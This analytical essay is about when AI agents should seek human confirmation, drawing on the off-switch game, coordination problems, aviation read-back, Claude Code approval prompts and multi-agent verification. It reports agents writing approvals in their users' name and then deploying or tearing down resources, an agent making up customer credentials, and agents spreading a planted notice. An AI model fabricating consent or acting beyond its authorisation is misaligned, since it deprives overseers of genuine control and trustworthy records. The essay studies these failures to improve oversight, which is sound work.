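The table shows how good the confirmer has to be for asking to pay, with the other figures unchanged.

| Chance that the goal is right | Catch rate above which asking pays |
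|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 99% | 75% |
| 99.5% | Asking never pays |

A smaller loss can also make the question not worth asking. If Ana could undo a mistake for 20 euros, even a confirmer with a catch rate of 0.9 would save her only 90 cents on average. That assumes she notices the mistake in time to undo it.

At p = 0.95, the risk of a wrong goal costs Ana 20 euros on average, which is the most that confirmation could save her. Ten questions at 2 euros each would cost just as much. Asking her once about the goal is usually a better use of her attention than asking about every click.

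The rule's weak point is that the agent has to estimate p. An agent that has lost the word "refundable" doesn't know that anything is missing, so it may put p at 0.995 and decide not to ask, even though Ana needed it to. The agent's maker can get a more reliable estimate by counting how often similar bookings turned out wrong. The maker can also use ordinary code to require a question before any non-refundable payment, however confident the model is.

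### How much a yes adds

Bayes' rule, which the hotel's agent used to weigh scraping against a real booking, also gives the probability that a goal is right after the confirmer has approved it:

P(right | yes) = p(1 − f) ÷ [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

With the Lisbon figures and a catch rate of 0.9, this is 0.9025 ÷ 0.9075, or 0.994. With a catch rate of 0.1, it is 0.9025 ÷ 0.9475, or 0.953, barely above the probability of 0.950 before the yes. Among 10,000 proposals, 500 would be wrong. The confirmer with the 0.1 catch rate would approve 450 of them, compared with 50 for the one with the 0.9 catch rate.

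The two yeses look the same in a log, but they aren't equally strong evidence that the goal is right. The strength of a yes depends on the ratio of the confirmer's approval rate for right goals to its approval rate for wrong ones. For the better confirmer the ratio is 0.95 to 0.1, or 9.5, and for the weak one it is 0.95 to 0.9, or about 1.06. A confirmer that approves everything has a ratio of 1, so its yes doesn't change the probability that the goal is right. People who approve by habit can come close to this, and so can language models that confirm things they haven't checked.

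A no does not prove that the goal is wrong. The better confirmer refuses 450 of the 500 wrong goals but also 475 of the 9,500 right ones, so slightly more than half of the goals it refuses are right. An agent should ask for the reason after a no, because dropping the task every time would lose many good bookings.

Ana's yes, unlike one from the hotel's agent, can give permission as well as evidence. The formula covers only the evidence. If Ana reads "you can't cancel this room" and agrees, she authorises the non-refundable booking as a goal, whatever she typed before.

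If the agent only asked "Shall I book the room now?", Ana's yes is hard to interpret because she may have thought she was approving a refundable room. The agent's maker might later cite her click as consent, but the question didn't describe what she was supposedly consenting to. Ana would probably catch more mistakes if the question included the cancellation terms, and adding them would take very little effort.

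### Why an agent might choose to wait

So far the rule describes what is good for Ana. An agent also needs a reason to follow it, since asking delays the task and may end it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would want to leave the decision to a human.

In one model, a robot is considering an action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what U is.

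Suppose Ana's agent thinks a booking has a 90% chance of being worth 40 euros to her and a 10% chance of costing her 100. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26 euros on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the agent waits for Ana's decision and she always decides correctly, she allows the good booking and stops the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 euros on average, 10 more than acting at once.

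Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. The agent loses nothing by waiting and learns from her decision whether the action is good for her. If she stops it, the agent avoids a mistake it didn't want to make.

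The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the booking is good, waiting gains only 1 euro. Human error also reduces the advantage. Suppose Ana gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether the booking is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 36 − 0.2 × 10 = 26.80 euros, barely more than the 26 euros from acting at once.

If Ana is wrong more than about 22% of the time, the agent does better by going ahead without her. An agent that is 99% sure stops waiting once her error rate passes about 2.5%, and an agent that is completely certain will wait only for a human who never errs. These results match the earlier rule if asking carries no penalty of its own and Ana's error rate is both the share of wrong goals she misses and the share of right goals she refuses.

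Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the advantage, Δ, for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, and π′ is its slope. The first term is therefore large when the agent is uncertain and the human responds to the action's value. C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess, and the second term is the loss the agent would expect if the human did so at random.

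Waiting isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason, so the car shouldn't offer one.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations where the agent received a noisy signal of what the human wanted, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of that signal. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff for a human who decides irrationally.

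The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent already wants what is best for the human, which may not hold if its maker earns a commission on expensive rooms. The second is that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

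*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the model somewhat more realistic by having the human communicate her preferences and the robot use machine learning to estimate how much she values each outcome. If she is only partly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about its estimates, and even then it may not. A learning system that produces a single best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, lacks this reason to leave the switch alone.

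### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Many deployed agents ask for confirmation before certain kinds of action, regardless of how doubtful the goal is. Wang and colleagues describe how asking the coding agent Claude Code to "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of approval requests, one for each file it writes and each command it runs. Researchers have proposed systems that adjust their requests to the risk, but none of the 21 deployed systems in the survey did so.

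By the rule above, this puts many of the questions in the wrong places. Most of the steps are harmless, so L is small and asking isn't worth the interruption. If the goal is wrong, each step towards it may still look ordinary, and none of the dozens of questions is about the goal. The requests can still stop a dangerous command, but that is a different purpose from checking the goal.

There is better evidence that clarifying questions help when agents do ask them. Wang and colleagues cite work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who found that realistic tasks often leave several connected points open. Letting agents clarify these points with a user raised task success by 74% in the best case, compared with working alone. This result shows how much the answers can help, but it is little evidence about when to ask, since an agent that asked about everything might have done just as well.

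To test whether an agent asks for confirmation at the right times, researchers need to include clear tasks as well as unclear ones, so that needless questions count against it. They also need tasks in which the agent is confident and wrong. Counting good and bad questions isn't enough, because asking needlessly and failing to ask when needed do different amounts of harm.

Suppose an agent makes 100 bookings with the Lisbon figures and five of the goals are wrong. If it never asks, the wrong bookings cost 2,000 euros in total. If it always asks a confirmer with a catch rate of 0.9, the expected total is 495 euros, made up of 200 for the questions, 95 for needless refusals and 200 for wrong goals that get through.

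A more selective agent might ask about only ten bookings, including four of the five with wrong goals. At 2 euros per question, its expected total is 586 euros, higher than the less selective agent's, because the one wrong goal it doesn't ask about costs 400. At 4 euros per question, the selective agent's total would be lower, at 606 euros against 695. It would also have an advantage if frequent questions made the confirmer less attentive.

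An agent can also ask too late, like the agents described earlier that asked for permission only after acting, and counting its questions won't reveal this. A yes by then can't prevent a loss and may make an unauthorised action look authorised.

### When the yes gets lost

A confirmation can get lost, like any other message. Suppose Ana's agent holds a room at another hotel and wants to release it only when it knows this hotel has confirmed. The hotel wants to turn other guests away only when it knows the agent has received the confirmation. The agent can send an acknowledgement, but it won't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and the hotel has the same problem if it replies.

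*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses this problem through the story of two generals on separate hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless sure that the other will too.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange could, and take the one that needs the fewest deliveries. The general who sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the exchange with the fewest deliveries. With no messages, the second general wouldn't know about the plan. So if a plan guarantees that neither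 general attacks alone, neither will ever attack.

The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge between two parties if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may get lost, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway. For example, two parties who can see the same clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock without exchanging messages.

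Even if messages always arrive, uncertainty about how long they take may prevent common knowledge. Suppose each message arrives either immediately or after exactly one second, and has no timestamp. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know whether the message took a second, so it can't be sure that the sender knows it arrived until later still. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes more time, and common knowledge would need infinitely many levels. Timestamps solve the problem if both parties share a clock.

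Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that the missing levels can matter even when the parties are willing to take a chance. Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action succeeds only in a rare situation, and only if both players take it. The first player sees whether the situation is the rare one. If it is, her computer emails the second player's, which automatically confirms, and the computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost.

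Suppose that in the rare situation, each player gains 10 if both take the risk, a player who takes it alone loses 20, and a player who plays safe gains nothing. One message in a hundred gets lost. If the second player receives no message, the ordinary situation is much more likely than a lost message, so he plays safe.

If the first player's email gets no confirmation, either the email or the confirmation got lost. A lost email is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because a confirmation can get lost only if the email arrived. If the email got lost, she would be taking the risk alone. Taking the risk is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, or about −5, so she plays safe too. The second player faces the same odds after sending his first confirmation, and the same reasoning applies to every later message. The players can exchange twenty emails and still both play safe, although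 each knows that the opportunity exists and that the other knows it.

The harm here comes from the endless confirmations. If the computers sent a single email and no confirmation, the first player could take the risk, since there would be a 99% chance that the second had received it, and would gain 9.70 on average. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players. They can then coordinate if the share of messages that fail stays below a limit that depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs above and independent failures, that limit would be one message in three.

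Bookings work in practice because the two parties don't have to act at the same instant with a guarantee that neither acts alone. Halpern and Moses point out that only such strict coordination needs common knowledge. When messages may get lost, no exchange can guarantee even that the second general eventually attacks, but an exchange can make it very likely. If one message in a hundred gets lost and the losses are independent, sending three copies leaves a one-in-a-million chance that none arrives.

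Systems can also tolerate a short disagreement. When a database keeps copies in several places, some copies record a new transaction later than others. A hotel can accept a similar gap if its agent records the booking before sending the confirmation. If the confirmation gets lost, Ana's agent can ask again under the same booking number, and the hotel's agent can answer from its record without booking a second room.

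People in conversation avoid endless confirmations in much the same way. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, one person reads out a book number, the other repeats it, the first says "yes" and the second says "thanks very much". Nobody has to confirm the thanks, because moving on to the next step is evidence that the previous one worked. For the hotel, the next step is the payment. It shows that Ana's agent received and accepted the offer, but it doesn't show that the room is the right one.

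## How much human approvers catch

In the Lisbon example, it was worth asking a confirmer whose catch rate was 0.9 but not one whose rate was 0.1. Those rates were illustrative, but the rates measured in real people vary almost as widely, depending on what they check and how they receive the question.

### Read-back by radio and telephone

When an air-traffic controller tells a pilot to climb, turn or change radio frequency, the pilot normally repeats the instruction and the controller listens for differences. The US rulebook, quoted in AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, requires the controller to "ensure that items read back are correct". The controller is therefore the confirmer, as Ana is when her agent repeats her request.

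*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio traffic in which controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots read back nine of them wrongly (0.77%), and eight of the nine errors involved a radio frequency. Controllers corrected seven of the nine (78%), but with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. A similar analysis from 1993 found almost the same error rate, and controllers had corrected 89% of the errors. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), which is about speech recognition for air-traffic control, cites research in which controllers detected up to 90% of errors.

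Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of recordings and also counted omissions. About two-thirds of pilots' responses left something out, and about 4% replaced or transposed something, such as a digit. Both became more common as messages covered more topics, such as an altitude and a heading together. They recommend at most three topics per message.

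Hospital laboratories use read-back when they telephone urgent test results. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, had the recipients of 822 calls repeat what they had heard. This exposed 29 errors (3.5%), which the callers corrected. Requesting and hearing the read-back took 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error found. These figures don't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the errors that both people on the line missed.

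In *An audit on the reporting of critical results in a tertiary institute*, Rensburg, Nutt and colleagues found 51 errors in 472 calls (10.8%) at a South African hospital. Nearly two-thirds of the errors concerned the patient's folder number, and without those the error rate was 3.8%.

Read-back works well when the message is short, its form is fixed and the listener already knows the right answer. A controller who has just given a frequency only has to check that the pilot repeats the same digits, not judge whether the frequency is sensible. In Kansas City, pilots got about one instruction in 130 wrong and controllers still noticed most of the errors, so people can stay alert to rare mistakes. But people can also hear what they expect to hear, and *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* advises controllers and pilots to watch for this.

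As in Lisbon, though, read-back can't expose a mistake in the original instruction. Lennertz and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of aircraft that lost radio contact in the same airspace. It attributed 14% of these losses to controllers giving the wrong frequency, which a pilot could have read back correctly.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Someone who approves an agent's individual steps has a harder job than a controller. For a long time, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. The agent writes the command shown in the prompt, so the user has no known answer to check it against. She has to work out what the command would do and whether her task requires it, often while busy with something else.

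Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and that constant clicking led to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the acceptance rate at 97%.

A high approval rate can come from careful users. If 2% of commands were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. How often users avoid the prompts is better evidence of whether they are careless. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

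Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

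Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from those totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

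Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue may well explain the drop. Unless the commands appeared at random points in the session, part of the drop could also come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more prompts and may check each one less carefully.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the post that announced auto mode as the default. The setting was also artificial, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. That may have made them less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. With more than a thousand testers, the margin of sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but this doesn't measure how well the figure applies to other people and tasks.

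Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, the people who used auto mode may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

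Catching a dangerous command is also different from catching a wrong goal. A command that deletes a database looks alarming whatever the task, but booking a non-refundable room looks normal. Ana might do worse than the testers because nothing in the prompt would alarm her, or better because she knows what she wants and can recognise it without understanding code.

The 13.6% figure also does not show how much people catch when they review carefully. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In the August post, it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

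### What a catch rate of 13.6% is worth

Suppose Ana catches wrong bookings at the testers' rate. With the Lisbon figures, asking her still costs 2.95 euros on average, including needless refusals, but it now prevents an average loss of only

0.05 × 0.136 × 400 = 2.72 euros.

By the rule derived earlier, the agent should go ahead without asking. If it asked and she said yes, the probability that the goal was right would rise only from 95.0% to 95.4%.

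But the difference is only 23 cents, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. Asking is worthwhile at the testers' early rate of 17%, where the gain is 3.40 euros, but not at their later rate of 5%, where the gain is 1 euro. The assumed false-rejection rate of 5% may also be too high for someone who approves by habit. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of all prompts, and most prompts are harmless, so they can hardly refuse much more than 3% of the harmless ones. At a false-rejection rate of 3%, the cost falls to 2.57 euros and asking Ana becomes slightly better than not asking.

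The size of the possible loss matters more than these details. If 5% of bookings are wrong and each wrong one would cost 4,000 euros, even an approver who catches only 5% of the errors prevents an average loss of 10 euros per booking, well above the cost of asking. An agent can therefore have good reason to ask an inattentive person about a large payment, although that person's approval would still be weak evidence that the payment is correct.

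### Inferring intent or letting users express it

Wang and colleagues, writing before Anthropic published its study, conclude that designers should improve the part people play in these decisions, though the testers' results could also support leaving the decisions to software. The researchers describe two ways to keep an agent in line with what its user wants. A second model can infer the user's intent from her prompt and judge the agent's actions against it, or the user can express her intent herself by writing rules, setting boundaries or approving actions.

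Their best argument for the second path is that only the user knows some of the necessary information. Ana hasn't told anyone that her meeting may move, so no model, however capable, can find that in her request. She has to supply it, but one sentence at the start would be enough.

Wang and colleagues also argue that using one model to guard another is circular, because a planted instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead the judge. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the judge reads. Claude Code's classifier, for example, receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages and files that the agent has read. Wang and colleagues accept that tight limits can make such a judge suitable for narrow decisions, but not for open-ended ones.

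They also argue that direct expression is more reliable than inference. A program can check with certainty whether a file is inside the folder the user has opened to the agent, while a model can only estimate whether reading a system's password file is relevant to fixing a web application. This argument is convincing for written rules but much less so for approval prompts, because a user who clicks by reflex expresses hardly any intent. It seems to support asking Ana once for her conditions, in a form that code can check, more than asking her to approve each step.

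Their April 2026 survey found no deployed system that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Their argument from industry practice has weakened somewhat since then, because in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. People still have a role in auto mode, since the agent can ask the user after a block, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

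Wang and colleagues agree that constant approval requests wear people out, but argue that systems should ask fewer questions and place them better. Low-risk actions would go ahead automatically, while high-risk ones would still need approval. The agent would also look for ambiguities before it starts work, when the user is already thinking about the task. As a precedent, they cite browser security warnings, which many users ignored until researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice the default.

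They also suggest that models could draft permission rules for users to edit, and cite a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without the approval rate in the same data. On Claude Code's prompts, a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time. A model that learns from habitual approvals may also draft rules that permit too much.

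### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic's data offer some support for asking for approval earlier. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

The overall rejection rate of 39% is a weighted average of the rates at which users reject bad plans and good ones. If users reject bad plans at least as often as good ones, they must therefore catch at least 39% of the bad ones. That is well above the testers' 13.6%, but a plan may count as bad here because of an awkward approach or an unnecessary step, so the figure doesn't show that users would notice a wrong goal.

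Closer reading is one possible reason users reject plans more often than single commands. A plan also contains more decisions to object to, and users may reject it just to get a revision. People whose agents present plans may have harder tasks or already be more careful. If these differences explain most of the gap, showing the same person a plan instead of an approval prompt wouldn't make them more attentive.

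Reviewing plans could work better than approving individual steps for other reasons, even if users read plans no more closely. Rejecting a plan is less disruptive than refusing a step because the agent hasn't started the work yet. Plans probably also appear less often, so people have less chance to get into the habit of approving them. And a plan can describe the task in the user's own terms, while understanding a shell command requires technical knowledge.

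A variation on Anthropic's experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give every tester the same tasks and insert the same wrong goal, placing it in the plan for some testers and in a later prompt for others. They would also need to count how often testers reject sound plans.

### Placing the questions

Ana's agent could borrow from read-back by sending her a short summary before it books that always lists the dates, the price per night and whether she gets a refund if she cancels, in that order. Like a controller, she knows the right answers, so she can spot a wrong one without judging the agent's methods. The limit of three topics doesn't carry over directly, because pilots have to remember a spoken message, while Ana can reread a screen. But a longer summary still takes more of her attention.

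The agent can't settle everything at the start. Wang and colleagues point out that new sub-goals emerge and circumstances change during a task. If the last refundable room sells after Ana has approved the plan, the agent should ask her again. Ordinary code can trigger this question by comparing the booking with the fields she approved.

It may also help to make Ana say more than yes. In *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (2014), anaesthetists who repeated an item of information were about eight times as likely to know it as those who gave no verbal response, and those who gave some other verbal response were about three times as likely. Some of this difference may arise because people who have taken something in are more likely to repeat it. Still, the agent could ask, "Do you want your money back if you cancel, or a room that costs 40 euros less a night?"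 Ana can't answer that with a yes, although she could still pick an option without thinking.

When the agent asks fewer questions, whatever selects them can miss wrong goals, and Ana never sees the ones it misses. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong bookings. Ana would have to catch more than 17% of those to beat the 13.6% she would catch if the agent asked her about every booking. The testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, and at that rate she would catch about as many wrong bookings while answering far fewer questions.

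## When the confirming agent is itself wrong

In Anthropic's test, software stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did, which is a clear reason to let a language model say yes or no in Ana's place. But a language model can fail in ways that a tired person can't. For instance, it may produce the yes without asking anyone.

### An approval nobody gave

In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the software developer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking the agent in January 2026 to preview an article on his own computer and name the five worst typos in the draft. The agent found five. It then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," took this for an instruction from him and published the draft with the typos. When he asked what had happened, it told him that he had written the message. He had switched the permission checks off, so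 the agent could publish without his approval.

In a milder case, the agent had failed to find some of the flights he wanted and asked whether it should search again. It then answered as if it were him, saying that this was enough and that he would look up the missing routes himself. In an April follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) reports cases from other users. One agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", about an expensive Nvidia processor, and attributed the order to its user. Another asked whether it should commit its progress and treated its own question as approval.

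These are one developer's reports and a few others posted online, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The cause is disputed. The model receives a conversation as one long text, with labels showing who wrote each part. Dwyer suspects that the software around the model sometimes puts the user's label on the model's own text. If so, the model is correctly reading a mislabeled record. Some of his readers doubted this because people have reported similar mix-ups with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. The mix-ups seem to occur mostly when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in.

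Whatever the cause, the record now contains a yes. A second model reviewing the conversation, or a person reading the log a month later, will find what looks like the user's consent. Software is also most likely to have replaced Ana's request with a summary in long conversations, so the same record could easily contain an invented approval and lack the word "refundable". Ana's agent would be safer if she gave her approval through a channel the model can't write to, such as a button whose clicks ordinary code records.

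### Customers played by a language model

Sometimes a counterpart answers but has lost track of what it wanted. This matters for a popular way of testing agents, used in τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent handles airline or shop requests from a customer played by a second language model. Before an irreversible transaction, the agent must summarise it and get the customer's explicit confirmation. The test then compares the final state of the database with a prepared target.

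If the simulated customer forgets a condition and says yes to the wrong flight, the agent fails even though it followed the rules. The score therefore mixes the agent's errors with the customer's. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 of these conversations for *The Verifier Tax*. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, as the customer and set its randomness high enough that the same task could go differently each time. The agents completed 5% to 29% of the tasks, depending on the set-up, but those percentages don't show how many of the failures started with the customer. Researchers could find out by comparing each of the customer's replies with the goal in its task before scoring the agent.

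In one of the shop conversations, the customer was reluctant to share personal details and asked for a different way to prove who they were. The agent made up the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345 and searched for them. The database accepted them and opened an account, and the test counted the task as a success. The search confirmed only that the system would accept the name, but the agent took it as proof that the customer was John Doe.

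### A supervisor built on the same model

Sah and colleagues also tested agents with a built-in verifier, which could reject a proposed action and give a reason. The agent could then revise its proposal, with up to three attempts per turn. After that, the last proposal went through regardless. In each set-up, the same model planned, acted and verified, with only its instructions changing between roles.

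The verifier reportedly intercepted 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions that gpt-oss-20b proposed in the shop tasks, yet at most 0.6% of those tasks ended in success without a violation. The 94.1% probably leaves out most of the cases where the model invented an identifier. By the study's count, gpt-oss-20b used invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of its shop conversations. A verifier that caught 94% of such proposals would have rejected about sixteen for every one that got through, but the verifiers issued only around 2,500 rejections in 1,980 conversations, or little more than one per conversation.

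A verifier with the same habits as the agent would probably miss errors like these. A model that produces "John Doe" as a plausible entry is likely to rate it as plausible when it reads it back. Stating the rules in the verifier's instructions didn't clearly help. On the airline tasks, GLM-4-9B's safe success rate was 5.3% with a general verifier and 4.7% with one that had the rules, a difference well within the margin of error.

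The experiment can't show how much of this comes from sharing a model, because Sah and colleagues never used a different model as an agent's verifier. But if the model behind Ana's agent has learned that travellers want the lowest price, a second copy of it will tend to approve the room at 120 euros for the same reason.

### What a second confirmer adds

Two confirmers are better than one only to the extent that they miss different things. Suppose each misses a share m of the wrong goals, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 the misses are independent, and at ρ = 1 the two always miss the same goals. The share that both miss is

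m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

If two confirming agents each miss 20% of wrong goals and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2² = 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. The second agent then misses 60% of the wrong goals that the first missed, compared with 20% when errors are independent.

For confirmers with different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

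m₁m₂ + ρ·√[m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)]

The counts from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands give a correlation of only about 0.09 between the testers' misses and the classifier's. Even if the misses had been independent, adding the testers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 90.5%, because the testers caught so few of the commands on their own.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between language models' errors on office tasks such as reconciling invoices. The last column applies these correlations to two confirmers that each miss 20%.

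| Source of the two answers | Correlation of errors | Wrong goals both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Different model families | 0.08 | 5.3% |
| Same model, with more random variation | 0.18 | 6.9% |
| Same model, without it | 0.42 | 10.7% |

Patel and colleagues, who work for the AI vendor Lyzr, are much more optimistic about using many models. They split a task into small steps, have several models carry out each step, group the answers by meaning and take the largest group. If too few answers agree, the system adds more models, up to thirteen. They claim that models with an error rate of 5% each can reach 3.4 errors per million this way, which is the "Six Sigma" standard in manufacturing.

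With independent errors, the arithmetic holds up. The chance that at least three of five models are wrong is 0.116%, and the chance that at least seven of thirteen are wrong is about one in a million. But Patel and colleagues also derive a limit for correlated errors:

(1 − ρ)·P + ρ·p

Here p is the error rate of one model and P is the error rate of the vote if errors were independent. With their own lowest correlation, 0.08, thirteen models give 0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05, or about 4,000 errors per million. The true rate may be lower, since this is a ceiling, but the formula doesn't support 3.4 per million. By the same formula, five models would cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.5%, which is well worth having, but eight more would only bring it down to 0.4%.

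Patel and colleagues say that eleven models could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. But by their own limit, eleven models would miss the target even with no correlation, at 5.8 errors per million, and thirteen could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. They seem to have mistaken 0.99, the share of errors that must be independent, for the share that may be correlated.

They concede that voting can't correct an error that all the models share, and the Lisbon booking has that kind of error. If thirteen models from thirteen companies read "Book the cheapest room for these dates", they will probably all choose the room at 120 euros. They would agree because the instruction is missing a word, so differences in their training won't help. One confirmer with Ana's original request would be a better check than all thirteen.

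When the models do have the relevant information, different models can catch each other's mistakes. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system built to search for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. The system accepted a claimed proof only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. In three of twelve reviews, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected, once calling it "mathematically rigorous". With Gemini as its only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times.

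No expert has examined the three attempts, though the problem remains open. Xu and colleagues point out that a second opinion from the same model might also have stopped the attempts. Twelve reviews of a single problem are too few to estimate a rate.

### How agents come to agree on an error

The confirmers discussed so far answered separately, but agents that read each other's messages can become correlated even if they started out independent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the first agent in a group. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in set-ups where some agents were explicitly assigned to review.

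Their model of the spread is simple. If each colleague who repeats the claim has a chance β of getting an agent to adopt it, and k colleagues repeat it in the same round, the agent adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k

In groups where everyone could read everyone else, the best fit was β = 0.37, which means that one colleague has a 37% chance of passing the claim on and three together have a 75% chance. Agents later dropped the claim at an estimated rate of only 2.5% per round. The three messages may all go back to the same notice, so an agent that treats them as independent support makes the same mistake as the hotel did when it counted forty price requests as forty pieces of evidence.

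How far an error spread also depended on which agent had it first. In LangGraph, where a central agent coordinates the others, an error planted with the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of them. Ana's agent would be in the coordinator's position if it handed out work to other agents.

The experiment shows how an error spreads once an agent holds it, but doesn't measure how often agents pick up errors. It also planted the outdated notice in the first agent's instructions, which an agent should normally believe, and a reviewer with only its colleagues' messages had little chance of discovering that the notice was outdated. Xie and colleagues' remedy splits messages into individual claims and keeps unverified ones out of the record that agents may treat as established. They report that it kept the error out of the final result in at least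 89% of runs.

When agents disagree, a majority vote ignores the reasons on each side. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "confabulation consensus" for several models converging on the same wrong rationale. Their method finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and has an auditing model compare the evidence for each side. Suppose three agents write that Ana wants the lowest price and two write that she asked for a refundable room. The auditor would focus on that disagreement and could settle it by checking her request.

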